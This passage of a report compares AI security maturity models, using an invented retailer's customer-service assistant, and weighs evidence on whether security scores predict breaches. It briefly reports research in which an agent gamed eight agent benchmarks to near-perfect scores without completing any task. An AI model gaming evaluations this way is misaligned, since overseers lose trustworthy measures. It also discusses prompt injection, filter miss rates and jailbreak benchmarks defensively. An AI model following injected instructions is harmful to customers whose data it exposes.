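Cochran recommends Stage 3 or above for most organisations with customer-facing AI, which would include the retailer. Practitioners tried the model in field assessments, and a panel with members from Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and elsewhere reviewed it. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentStripes* that its evidence-capped scoring has no peer-reviewed validation.

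### OWASP's grid: matching governance to agents

OWASP's second maturity model for AI, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, is part of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Ariel Fogel, a co-leader of that report, complained at the launch that most organisations were deploying agents faster than they could govern them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). The model therefore has two axes, with nine tiers for what an organisation runs and five levels for how well it governs what it runs, which makes 45 cells. The first six tiers are as follows.

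| Tier | What the organisation runs |
|---|---|
| AT0 | "Shadow AI", tools that staff have adopted without approval |
| AT1 | An assistant that a vendor controls entirely |
| AT2 | An AI platform with access to the organisation's data, but unable to run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that staff set up without writing code, and which acts on real data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code |
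| AT5 | An agent that the organisation built and controls itself |

The remaining tiers extend the scale up to multi-agent systems. A higher tier is not an achievement, and it doesn't always mean more risk. For example, an unapproved tool at AT0 could easily be more dangerous than a vendor's assistant at AT1.

The governance levels run from worse to better. At Level 0, an organisation hasn't recognised that agents bring risks of their own. At Level 1, it runs pilot projects under generic AI policies, without defined limits on what the agents may do. At Level 2, it has formal policies, a named owner, logs and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors its agents only periodically. Level 3 requires real-time monitoring and a way to pause an agent. The highest level has automated enforcement that adapts as conditions change.

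The organisation finds the cell for each agent and checks its colour. Green means governance matches the deployment, yellow means the security and governance teams may not have full oversight, and red means governance is inadequate for the agent. Fogel's advice was "Don't operate in the red cells." According to Cycode, OWASP marks a few combinations as unfit to deploy below governance level 3, and treats shadow AI as something to eliminate because an organisation can't govern it in place.

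A firm with an agent in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the firm's existing controls are enough. The second option is the grid's best feature, because taking away an agent's ability to run code can make a firm safer within a day but earns the firm little or no credit under the other three models.

Placing the agents takes judgement because each governance level combines several conditions. A firm with a named owner and good logs but no human approval step is somewhere between Levels 1 and 2. A firm needs to place only the agents it has, so it seems unfair of Cycode, which sells security for software development, to object that nobody can populate forty-five cells. Finding the agents is the slow part, and Cycode reports that OWASP expects this to take several quarters.

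### One invented retailer under all four models

The customer-service assistant's owner makes a useful test case. The company is invented, and so are these facts about it:

- It has an AI policy that covers agents, a committee with a written charter, and AI entries in its risk register.
- Staff keep a list of approved AI systems by checking three sources by hand. They know the list has gaps, and it omits an agent that somebody in marketing set up.
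- The assistant has its own credentials and a named owner, and can read only the signed-in customer's orders. The retailer logs everything the assistant does and reviews the logs monthly.
- Outside testers tried prompt injections on the assistant and wrote a report that matches its defences to ATLAS techniques.
- Developers use coding agents that run code under the developers' own accounts, without any special rules.
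- Staff have rehearsed their response to a prompt injection, but nobody has written the procedure down.
- The security team uses no AI itself, and nobody has tested whether the assistant treats some customers worse than others.

The SANS questionnaire gives the most precise-looking result.

| Pillar | Answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Inventory 2; suppliers 3; agents' identities 2; testing 3; secure development 2 | 2.4 |
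| Utilize | 1 for all five questions | 1.0 |
| Govern | Policy 3; committee 3; risk register 3; incidents 2; training 2 | 2.6 |

The raw score is 0.35 × 2.4 + 0.30 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 2.6 = 2.05, so the retailer is at Stage 2. The Minimum Pillar Rule also caps it at that stage, because it scored only 1 in Utilize. If the retailer had written down its incident procedure, the incident answer would have scored 3, adding 0.07 to the raw score.

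The same facts could have put the retailer at a different stage, because the questionnaire has one description for scores of 0 and 1, and a respondent whose firm fits it can choose either score. If the retailer had picked 0 for every Utilize question, its raw score would have been 1.75, and the Minimum Pillar Rule, as SANS words it, would have put the retailer at Stage 1.

Under AISMM, the retailer's programme might look like this after the half-hour exercise:

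| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| 3 | Governance; applications; risk and provider assessment |
| 2 | Organisation management; identity and access; security monitoring; infrastructure; models; data; privacy, compliance and audit; incident response |
| 1 | AI-supported development and supply chain |

Reconciling three sources by hand is one of the Alliance's examples of Level 2. Development is at Level 1 because the retailer has taken no specific measures for its coding agents. The level descriptions are qualitative, so another assessor might reasonably place one or two of the other categories a level higher or lower.

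AIMA rates each practice separately. Suppose the retailer can answer "yes" to all the Level 1 and Level 2 questions on security testing, and to all the Level 1 questions and some of the Level 2 questions on policy and compliance. It gets Level 2 for security testing and Level 1+ for policy and compliance. Its rating for fairness is Level 0. The rating for incident management depends on the wording of the questions. If a Level 1 question requires a written procedure, the retailer fails that level however well its staff performed in the rehearsal. The missing document lowers the score by 0.07 in the SANS model, but could lower the AIMA rating by a whole level.

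OWASP's grid places each agent separately. The assistant is at AT5 because the retailer built it, and its named owner, logs and monthly reviews suggest governance at about Level 2. The coding agents are at AT4 with Level 1 governance at best, and the marketing agent is at AT0. From the general meaning of the colours, the coding agents look red and the assistant looks yellow, since an attacker could have weeks before the next review. These colours are estimates, because OWASP's table sets the actual colour of each cell. The retailer should shut down the marketing agent or bring it under an approved process.

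### Why no table can convert one result into another

The retailer's twelve AISMM levels have a mean of 2.17, close to its SANS score of 2.05. A few small changes at the retailer show that this is a coincidence.

| Change | AIMA | AISMM | SANS | OWASP's grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The security team learns to use AI well, raising Utilize from 1 to 3 | None | None | Up by 0.6 | None |
| Staff test the assistant for unfair treatment of customers | Fairness may rise | Probably none | None | None |
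| Staff write down the incident procedure | Incident management may rise a level | Incident response may rise | Up by 0.07 | Probably none |
| Developers switch to coding tools that can't run code | None | Probably none | None | The tools leave AT4 |

No table can convert AISMM levels into SANS scores, because the same twelve levels can correspond to different scores. When the retailer's security team learns to use AI, the retailer's SANS score rises from 2.05 to 2.65, but its AISMM levels stay the same. SANS gives the security team's own use of AI 30% of the default weight, while the Cloud Security Alliance deliberately excluded it from AISMM.

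The other pairs fail in similar ways. AIMA includes fairness, which none of the SANS questions covers. Cochran assigns incidents of harmful bias to a firm's legal or risk staff and treats them separately from security incidents. A firm's position in the grid depends on what it runs, so one retailer can be in a green cell while another with identical policies is in a red one.

Converting all the results to percentages wouldn't help, because the starting points also differ. A firm that has done nothing is at Level 0 in AIMA and in OWASP's grid but at Level 1 in AISMM and Stage 1 in the SANS model. The steps aren't equal either. The Alliance warns that moving from Level 4 to Level 5 is often especially hard, and none of the models specifies a fixed reduction in risk for each level gained.

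A retailer that needs one of these results for a plan should therefore choose the model that matches its question and keep using it. AISMM suits a head of security dividing a budget among twelve areas, and the grid suits the person deciding whether a particular agent should go live. A firm that also has to answer to lawyers and privacy staff might prefer AIMA. The SANS questionnaire is quick and gives a board one number, but the board should also see the three pillar scores.

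### A level for one release of an agent

None of the four models rates the assistant itself. The grid comes closest, but its levels describe the governance around an agent. Naik and colleagues designed AgentStripes to rate a single released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". It covers 40 capabilities, such as limiting every run and protecting secrets.

In AgentStripes, an assessor rates each capability from 0 to 3 and separately records how strong the evidence is, from documentation up to independent testing. This distinguishes a half-finished safeguard from a good one without documents, whereas a SANS answer of 2 can mean either. The retailer could earn at most two stripes with documents and code alone. To earn a third, it would have to show the required safety behaviours in actual runs of the assistant.

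Naik and colleagues tried the model on 30 public agents written in Python. Language models judged each agent using only its code and documentation. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The other twelve got no definite level because the language models' input lacked the necessary files.

The judges were fairly consistent when they rated the same evidence again, with 27 of 30 results unchanged. But the levels depended heavily on which files the judges saw, and only 11 of 22 stayed the same when the researchers changed the selection. The minimum requirements for each level, not the scoring weights, decided the results. Naik and colleagues revised the rules after seeing the first results and have yet to calibrate the model's settings, so the stripes are provisional.

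## Do organisations with higher scores have fewer security failures?

The rules behind these levels reflect their creators' judgement about what makes a firm or product secure. To test that judgement, researchers would have to score many firms and then see which ones suffer breaches. If the firms with higher scores suffer fewer, the score has predictive validity. Similar tests, by researchers on open-source software and by an insurance broker on companies' ordinary networks, have had mixed results.

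### What a fair comparison requires

To test this, a study has to score firms before it measures outcomes. Otherwise, a firm that tightens its security after a breach and then scores itself will have both a high score and a breach, which makes good security look ineffective. The outcome also has to be separate from the score. If firms earn points for having no known vulnerabilities, high scorers will have fewer known vulnerabilities whatever else they do.

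Larger organisations may have both higher scores and more breaches. A large bank, for example, can afford more security specialists than a small shop, but it also attracts more attackers. A study therefore needs enough firms to compare large banks with other large banks.

The hardest thing to adjust for is how thoroughly each firm looks for flaws. Suppose two online retailers each launch a chat assistant with 20 flaws. The first retailer finds 18 and fixes all 18. The second finds three and fixes one. The first has recorded six times as many flaws as the second, even though its assistant has only two left and the second's has 19.

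| | First retailer | Second retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 18 | 3 |
| Known flaws still open | 0 | 2 |
| All remaining flaws | 2 | 19 |

The first retailer looks six times worse when judged by the number of flaws found. Only the last row matters to an attacker, and nobody can observe it directly.

A score can also predict breaches even if the practices it measures don't prevent them. For example, well-run firms might score highly and also hire careful engineers, whose work keeps attackers out. A buyer could still use such a score to choose between suppliers, but a security manager would waste money trying to raise it.

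### Two studies of open-source packages

OpenSSF Scorecard is a free tool that checks software projects on GitHub for up to 18 security practices, such as having a second person review each change. It gives each practice a score from 0 to 10 and averages the scores, with more weight on practices that address greater risks. Because the tool is automatic, researchers can score far more projects than BSIMM's assessors could score organisations through interviews. But it scores projects instead of organisations, so the results are only indirect evidence about maturity models.

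Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, studied 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of reusable JavaScript and Python code. Packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Each extra point was associated with about half an additional vulnerability, compared with an average of about two per package. The relationship was weak, since the score explained only 4% of the variation.

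They also tried to predict the counts from individual practices, and the best of their four models explained 12% of the variation. They still concluded that four practices, including code review, would improve a package's security, because the models relied heavily on them. That doesn't follow, because a model can also rely on a practice when packages that use it have *more* reported vulnerabilities.

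Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied the same question with a much larger sample and got the opposite answer. They ran a regression that adjusted for differences between projects, and they also matched projects that scored above the median with similar projects that scored below it.

| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,422 npm and PyPI packages, all with at least one reported vulnerability | 146,951 npm projects, many with no vulnerabilities |
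| Outcome | Vulnerabilities ever reported in the package | Vulnerabilities still open in the project or in outside code it depends on |
| Adjustment | None | Age, size, developer activity, downloads and number of dependencies |
| Result | 0.5 more vulnerabilities per point | Fewer vulnerabilities: regression coefficient of −1.4, matched difference of −1.9 |

The size of the 2025 effect is hard to pin down. Zahan and Williams interpret the coefficient as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. But their type of regression models the logarithm of the expected count, so a coefficient of −1.4 multiplies the count by

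$$e^{-1.4} \approx 0.25$$

which is a fall of about 75% per point. The matched difference is also ambiguous. A fall of 1.9 vulnerabilities would be about 12% of the mean, which was 16.4. If the matching used the logarithms that Zahan and Williams calculated earlier in the analysis, the same figure means a fall of about 85%.

### Why the answers differ

The two studies' results could both be right because they counted different things. The 2022 study counted flaws found, as in the first row of the retailers' table, and the 2025 study counted known flaws still open, as in the second row. A project that looks hard for flaws and fixes them promptly does badly on the first measure and well on the second.

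Popularity probably explains some of the 2022 result. The packages averaged 72 million downloads a year, and Zahan and colleagues suggest that widely used packages attract more testing and more attacks, and therefore more reports. They didn't adjust for popularity. They also left out every package without a reported vulnerability, which excluded nearly all of the roughly 959,000 packages with scores, so they couldn't tell whether high-scoring packages are more likely to have no reported vulnerabilities.

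Timing may also have contributed. Scorecard measured practices over the previous 90 days, but the vulnerabilities could be years old. Some maintainers may have adopted better practices in response to those vulnerabilities.

The 2025 result has a different problem, because the outcome appears to be part of the score. One of Scorecard's checks gives a project 10 for having no open vulnerabilities, 9 for having one, and 0 for having ten or more. Zahan and Williams took their vulnerability counts from this check. They excluded it when they studied individual practices, but apparently not when they used the overall score.

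The vulnerability check could affect the overall score considerably. Suppose the tool gets usable results for ten checks, including this one, with a combined weight of 57.5. The vulnerability check has a weight of 7.5, or 13% of the total, so having ten open vulnerabilities instead of none would lower the overall score by 1.3 points. That is a large difference, since about 90% of the projects scored 3.6 or less. The 2022 study did not have this problem because none of its packages had an open vulnerability, so the check gave them all the same result.

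The overlap can't explain everything, because four of the five most important individual practices were also associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. One of the four was declaring a software licence, which can't prevent a vulnerability but is probably a sign of a well-run project. The same may be true of the other three. The fifth practice, code review, was associated with more open vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed.

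Zahan and Williams also measured how long projects kept using outside code with a known vulnerability after a fixed version was released. The average was nearly three years. After matching, high-scoring projects took about 75 days longer to update than lower-scoring ones. Larger and newer projects with high scores were faster, while smaller and older ones were slower.

The 2025 study is the better of the two, and it provides some evidence that high-scoring projects leave fewer known vulnerabilities open. But it measured scores and vulnerabilities at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Neither study counted attacks.

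### Twelve years of BSIMM assessments

BSIMM's assessors return to some firms every few years, so their records show which practices spread. In *Infiltrating Security into Development*, Weir, Migues and colleagues analysed the 322 assessments from 2008 to 2020, which covered 211 firms, 70 of them more than once. The analysis covers the 43 activities that fall to developers, testers and IT staff.

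Twelve of these activities appeared in more than half of the assessments since 2015, and firms tended to adopt them before the others. They include hiring outside penetration testers and tracking bugs in live software until somebody fixes them. From 2015 to 2020, the use of activities that prevent flaws roughly doubled, while the use of activities that detect them rose by about 30%. Between assessments, firms most often added an inventory of their live applications. Mandatory code review was among both the five activities firms most often added and the five they most often dropped.

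The activities of security specialists changed too. In their companion article on the same firms, Weir and colleagues found that the share with a review board for security standards rose from 27% in 2015–16 to 52% in 2019–20. The share using a list of their most common bugs to drive improvements fell from 20% to 9%.

BSIMM's assessors don't record incidents, so their data can't show whether the practices prevented breaches. Weir and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the 12 most common activities are likely to be the most cost-effective. That would be reasonable if firms kept the activities that worked and dropped the rest.

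Weir and colleagues suggest that firms adopt prevention later because its benefits are hard to demonstrate to whoever controls the budget, whereas a team that detects flaws can point to them. Only two of the 12 common activities are preventive, even though Weir and colleagues cite research that found prevention more cost-effective. If this explanation is right, an activity can become common because it is easy to justify, even when another is more cost-effective.

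Some of the cited research includes outcomes. Kwon and Johnson studied 2,386 healthcare organisations and found that those that invested in security before an incident had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one. This is closer to the evidence a maturity model needs, although it compares when organisations invested rather than their levels of maturity.

The BSIMM team could run a similar test by matching the firms it has assessed with public records of breaches. Outside researchers can't easily do this, because the assessments are confidential and the version of the data prepared for academic analysis was anonymous.

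### Questionnaire answers and insurance claims

Insurance brokers have data on both security practices and failures, since their clients answer security questionnaires and later make claims. Marsh's *Cyber Self-Assessment Guide* describes the broker's questionnaire as a baseline assessment of the maturity of a client's security programme. The completed form can also serve as an insurance application, which gives clients a reason to present themselves well.

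Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by Marsh's parent company, compares the answers with claims by US clients from November 2020 to November 2021. Overall, 9.6% of organisations reported an event, whether or not it led to an insured loss. For each question, the analysts calculated a "signal strength":

$$\text{Signal strength} = \frac{P(\text{event} \mid \text{"no"})}{P(\text{event} \mid \text{"yes"})}$$

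A ratio of 2 means organisations without the control had events twice as often. The last two columns of this table are estimates calculated from the ratio, the share of organisations that answered "yes", and the overall rate of 9.6%.

| Control | Signal strength | Answered "yes" | Event rate if "yes" | Event rate if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on all systems | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45% |
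| Software that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12% |
| Aims to patch high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11% |
| Fake phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Aims to patch critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% | 7.6% | 12% |

Marsh McLennan concludes that enforcing secure settings reduces the chance of a successful attack far more than any other control it studied. But the ratio behind this conclusion, about 5.5, depends on the 4% of organisations that answered "no", and Marsh McLennan publishes neither the number of respondents nor a margin of error. If 500 organisations had answered, 20 would have said "no" and about nine of those would have had an event. Three fewer events would lower the ratio to about 3.7.

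The control with the largest ratio also isn't the one with the most room for improvement. If the differences were entirely causal, getting the remaining 4% of organisations to comply with it would lower the overall rate from 9.6% to 8.1%, while getting every organisation to patch high-severity flaws within a week would lower it to 5.0%.

It's doubtful that the controls themselves caused these differences, though, because the analysts considered each control separately and didn't adjust for firm size. Critical flaws are worse than high-severity ones, so patching them quickly should matter at least as much, yet the question about critical flaws has the smaller ratio. Perhaps the few firms that patch even the less urgent flaws within a week are unusually disciplined about everything.

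Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Organisations that required it for administrators had events about 18% *more* often than those that didn't, a ratio of 0.85. Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect. Larger targets may be more likely to require it. The analysts also don't state that the answers came before the claims, so some organisations may have introduced it after an attack. Organisations that required it for administrators, remote logins and sensitive data had events less often, with a ratio of 1.44.

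A later analysis gives more detail on how fully organisations use each control. It covered thousands of organisations and found that the quality of staff training mattered more than the number of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each increase of 25 percentage points in the share of laptops and workstations monitored by software for signs of attack went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, full coverage would go with a fall of about 34%. This supports SAMM's practice of asking how many applications an activity covers, because a yes-or-no answer would miss most of the difference.

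Marsh also found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious event. Marsh suggests that planning leads firms to strengthen other controls, since a rehearsal doesn't itself block an intruder. Asking about rehearsals in a questionnaire could therefore help predict breaches, but a firm that held rehearsals and changed nothing else might see no benefit.

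Marsh has a commercial interest in these findings because it arranges insurance, sells security advice, and encourages clients to use the results to look better to insurers. Its data are also private, so outsiders can't check the calculations. Still, some results are awkward for the industry. Multi-factor authentication was one of the three controls that insurers raised most often, but answers to the individual questions about it predicted very little.

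The published ratios also concern single questions and one group of three questions, so they don't show whether a firm's overall maturity score predicts its claims. Insurers would profit from a score that did. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that insurers still struggle to tell clients apart by risk, partly because they can see little of a client's internal security. This admission is somewhat more credible because the Geneva Association, which published it, represents insurers, and the rest of the publication argues for buying more insurance.

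### How to test the scores for AI products

None of these studies tested an AI maturity score or answers to the AI-CAIQ. AISMM came out in May 2026, so nobody could yet have compared its ratings with a full year of later incidents. AICM is only ten months older.

The main obstacle to a direct test is that incidents are rare. Suppose a study compares equal numbers of high and low scorers, and the high scorers have a third fewer failures. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates in the two groups, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

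$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Outcome | Assumed average failure rate | Total sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported cyber event in a year, at Marsh McLennan's rate | 9.6% | About 1,840 firms |
| An incident through an AI product in a year | 1% | About 19,400 firms |
| Failure in a standard attack test | 50% | About 190 products |

The second and third rates are guesses, but the contrast would survive different guesses. An attack test is therefore the practical place to start.

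Researchers could study about 200 customer-service assistants that can look up orders, like the retailer's. Outside assessors would score each assistant against AISVS, and its owner would fill in the AI-CAIQ. A separate team that hasn't seen the scores would then attack a copy of each assistant containing invented customer records, spending the same number of hours on each. The researchers would record whether the team obtains another customer's order and how long that takes.

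Giving every assistant the same hours of testing keeps a firm from appearing less secure just because it looks harder for flaws. The attackers should choose their methods without consulting AISVS. Otherwise the study would run similar tests twice, and agreement between the results would be expected.

Researchers should also check whether the score improves predictions based on facts that a buyer could learn in five minutes, such as the size of the firm, the model it uses and what the assistant can access. If those facts predict failures equally well on their own, there is little reason to answer 320 questions. Researchers should record partial adoption too, as *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) does by replacing BSIMM's yes-or-no result with five values. They could also write their statistical programs using a scrambled copy of the data, as Weir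 and colleagues did, so that they can't adjust the tests to suit the results.

An attack test leaves out much of what a security programme does, such as noticing an attack and limiting the damage. To help study these parts, insurers could add a few questions from AICM or AISMM to the forms their clients already fill in, and compare the answers with claims over the following years. Pain and Romanosky note that some policies now cover malicious interference with a firm's training data, so insurers should eventually receive a few of the relevant claims.

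To find out whether raising a score makes a product safer, the researchers could randomly choose half of the lowest-scoring assistants. The owners of those assistants would meet the missing AISVS requirements immediately, while the other owners would wait three months. The attackers would then retest both groups before the second began its repairs, without knowing which assistants had already been repaired.

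## Which parts of the comparison with software hold for AI products?

Until somebody runs such a study, the case for AI maturity scores rests mainly on a comparison with software. People who make the comparison usually assume that the practices software teams already use will also protect AI products, which is largely true. They also assume that a firm that follows those practices consistently will have more secure AI products. The mixed results of the Scorecard studies already made this doubtful for ordinary software, and it is more doubtful for AI.

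### The software in an AI product

Most of the retailer's customer-service assistant is ordinary software. It has a web page, a login, a database account, a secret key for the provider's service and a program that fetches orders. An attacker who steals the key or breaks into the build tools doesn't need to know anything about language models. Access control, build security, supplier checks and rehearsed incident response protect these parts just as they protect the retailer's checkout page.

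The same practices help against some attacks that do involve the model. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full 2026 list, and at least five of the ten risks have close counterparts in older software: leaks of sensitive information, flaws from suppliers, programs with more permissions than they need ("excessive agency"), runaway use of computing resources, and output that another program accepts without checking. The order-records rule deals with excessive agency, and a developer could have written the same rule for a call centre's software twenty years ago.

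*Critical AI Security Guidelines*, from the SANS Institute, has eight categories of control. A software security team would be familiar with access control, data protection, supply chain management, monitoring and governance. It would have more to learn about limiting a model's behaviour and handling the model's inputs and outputs.

The OWASP SAMM team took a similar position in January 2026. SAMM doesn't mention AI, but the team thinks AI systems need its core practices, which include threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), security requirements, testing and incident response. The team plans to revise SAMM's wording and add guidance on problems such as prompt injection, but keep its core structure.

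The team also acknowledges that SAMM's practices on policy and compliance cover risks such as data poisoning only "at a high, structural level". The retailer could have a policy requiring someone to approve all training data, but that person might not know how to recognise tampering. The team therefore calls SAMM a starting point and sends readers to more specific frameworks for the controls themselves. More of these keep appearing, and OWASP added an Agent Control Standard in September 2026. Calling SAMM a starting point is a modest claim, and the overlap with ordinary software supports it, although the team has an obvious interest in finding SAMM still relevant.

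### Extending secure development to models

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a set of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends it to the development of AI models, often by widening an existing practice. For example, a firm that keeps its source code in secure storage should do the same with its model weights, training pipelines and reward models, which score another model's answers during training. A firm that already controls who can change its code has most of what it needs to do this.

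Other practices are harder to extend to AI. Ordinary version control works for the source code that defines a model's architecture, but the final weights exist only after training, and Booth and colleagues point out that it is difficult to track everything that went into them. They advise organisations to apply secure practices as far as possible and to document the parts that those practices don't cover. Maturity models could include similar documentation, since a buyer would learn more from a supplier that lists what its process doesn't cover than from one that reports only a maturity level.

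SP 800-218A covers building a model into other software, but not deploying or operating the result. The retailer could use it while connecting the assistant to the order tool, but would need other guidance for monitoring customers' messages. Booth and colleagues describe the document as "not a checklist to follow", because some tasks won't apply to every organisation. A supplier that advertised the percentage of tasks it had completed would be misusing the guidance.

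### What BSIMM16 found about AI

BSIMM16 might look like evidence that software security programmes have already adapted to AI products. In its announcement, Black Duck highlights three changes.

| Activity | Reported increase | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Using attack intelligence to track new AI vulnerabilities | 10% | Possibly both AI products and code written by AI |
| Ranking risks to decide where code from language models is safe to deploy | 12% | Code written by AI |
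| Adding custom rules to automated code review for flaws typical of AI-generated code | 10% | Code written by AI |

Most of this concerns AI-generated code, which is a different subject from AI products. The retailer's checkout page wouldn't be an AI product even if a coding assistant had written all of it, whereas the customer-service assistant is one even if people wrote every line of its code. Black Duck's commentary on the results also deals mostly with AI-generated code, which can look clean and professional while omitting crucial security controls. That is a real problem, but solving it would not stop the customer-service assistant from following a malicious message.

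The increases are also hard to interpret. If 55 of the 111 firms now use attack intelligence in this way, a rise of 10% means about five more firms, while a rise of ten percentage points means about 11. Some of the change could come from different firms taking part.

Black Duck sees BSIMM16's unchanged structure as a sign that security practices have become mature and stable. But the structure may also be unchanged because BSIMM tends to miss work that firms don't yet treat as a separate effort, as it did with secrets management. The unchanged list of activities therefore doesn't show whether firms are protecting their AI products under existing activities or doing little to protect them.

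However, AI-written code does affect how to read the older scores. The SAMM team warns of "maturity inflation", where a firm starts producing perhaps ten times as much software and its earlier score no longer describes its software. The team recommends reassessment, but this won't always reveal the problem. Suppose the retailer had documented the build for nine of its ten applications, and has now done so for 90 of 100. Its answer to SAMM's question is still "most or all", so its score doesn't change, although undocumented builds have risen from one to ten.

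### The argument against a security meter

The most direct discussion of whether AI can follow software's path is *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group in Virginia. McGraw (2026), who co-founded BIML and co-created BSIMM, lists Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett as co-authors.

BIML mainly criticizes benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that produce a score. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they have seen the answers. Benchmarks also tend to measure narrow performance. BIML cites UC Berkeley research which found that an agent could exploit eight prominent AI agent benchmarks to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task.

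Many security benchmarks also measure the wrong thing, because they tend to test how well an AI system performs security tasks rather than how secure it is. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* that McGraw made this point at a meeting of standards bodies. A model could be excellent at finding flaws in other people's code and still follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a delivery note.

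BIML also argues that security is an emergent property of a whole system. Suppose two retailers rent the same model, but only one has the order-records rule. One product is much more dangerous than the other, but the model's benchmark score is the same for both, and better benchmark questions wouldn't change that.

Better benchmarks could solve some of the other problems. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop that April, describes three classes of weakness in the benchmarks for agents that do security work, proposes countermeasures, and suggests future benchmarks that evolve with the threats. This supports BIML's criticism of current benchmarks but doesn't imply that good ones are impossible.

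MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, is more optimistic. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something it should refuse. The benchmark compares a system's results on standard safety tests with its results under attack, on the same criteria. The size of the drop could help the retailer choose between two models, but it wouldn't show whether a customer can obtain a stranger's order, because that also depends on the order tool.

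If benchmarks can't measure the security of AI products, the alternative is to measure firms' processes, as the software industry eventually did. BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when security specialists concentrated on penetration testing and on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. Today, most of them talk about prompt injection and red teaming, or simulated attacks on AI. Over the past three decades, software specialists added code analysis, then design analysis, and eventually BSIMM's measurement of what firms do. BIML thinks a similar move will "probably" work for AI.

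The history of software security shows that the industry adopted process measurement, but not that software became safer as a result. BSIMM's creators began by studying nine firms that already had software security programmes. A similar model for AI products would need firms with established ways of securing them, and there can't be many if the field is where software was in 1998, eleven years before BSIMM appeared. Still, AI security has a head start because it can borrow the methods that software specialists had to invent. BIML has already applied design analysis to machine learning in general and to large language models, in reports from 2020 and 2024 that McGraw discussed with USENIX.

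BIML recommends cleaning up "WHAT piles", apparently its term for the data from which models learn, and managing risk through good assurance processes. If the retailer wanted to train its model further on old chats, it could start by removing customers' addresses and any text that looks like an attempt to instruct the model. This would reduce the risk of leaks and poisoning, whether or not it improved the retailer's score. Choosing the assurance processes is harder because there is little evidence about which ones prevent failures.

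### A filter that usually works

Suppose the retailer adds a prompt-injection filter to the assistant, using a second model that reads each incoming message and blocks any that look like an attack. An assessor can confirm that the filter is switched on and checks every message, and would probably give the retailer full credit for it, even though it misses 2% of attacks.

In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker types database commands into something like a search box. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. This works reliably wherever developers do it properly, so the main question is whether they have done it everywhere. SAMM's answers suit that question because they measure coverage.

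There is no equally clean separation in a language model, which receives both the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as text. Booth and colleagues identify this blurring of code and data as a challenge particular to AI. The retailer's filter can therefore cover 100% of messages and still fail. If it misses a share $m$ of attacks, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

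$$P = 1 - (1 - m)^k$$

| Number of attempts | Filter misses 2% | Filter misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who sends the same message 50 times will probably get much the same result each time, while one who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the table shows. In either case, both filters could get a "yes" on a questionnaire.

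*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends reporting results over repeated trials instead of a single average. If attacks are independent, the retailer's filter, which blocks 98% of them, has a 36% chance of stopping 50 in a row. A buyer would probably react quite differently to these two descriptions of the same performance. The survey also recommends looking at near misses, such as an unsafe action that an agent later reverses, which a record of success or failure would omit.

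Software security has unreliable safeguards too, such as spam filters and human code reviewers. A sensible design doesn't depend on any one of them. The order-records rule still works when the assistant's filter fails, so an assessor with an hour to spend should probably check the rule first.

### Behaviour learned from data

A reviewer can find the line in the order tool's code that checks the customer's identity, but no single line in the model determines whether the assistant follows an instruction in a delivery note. That behaviour comes from training and depends on a vast number of weights. Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly, so a careful review of the training code might reveal little about how the finished model behaves.

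A maturity model can adapt by putting more emphasis on training data and on tests of the finished product. AIMA does some of this by adding a domain for data management.

But a good development process is weaker evidence of security for AI products than for ordinary software. Two teams with equally good records of their data could train models that differ in how readily they follow malicious instructions, and their maturity levels wouldn't show the difference. Large software systems can also surprise the people who reviewed them, but developers can usually trace the surprise to particular code. Booth and colleagues describe AI development as "still much more of an art than an exact science".

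The retailer's filter has the same problem because it is also a trained model. Even if its supplier documented the training perfectly, the retailer would still have to attack the filter to find out that it misses 2% of attempts.

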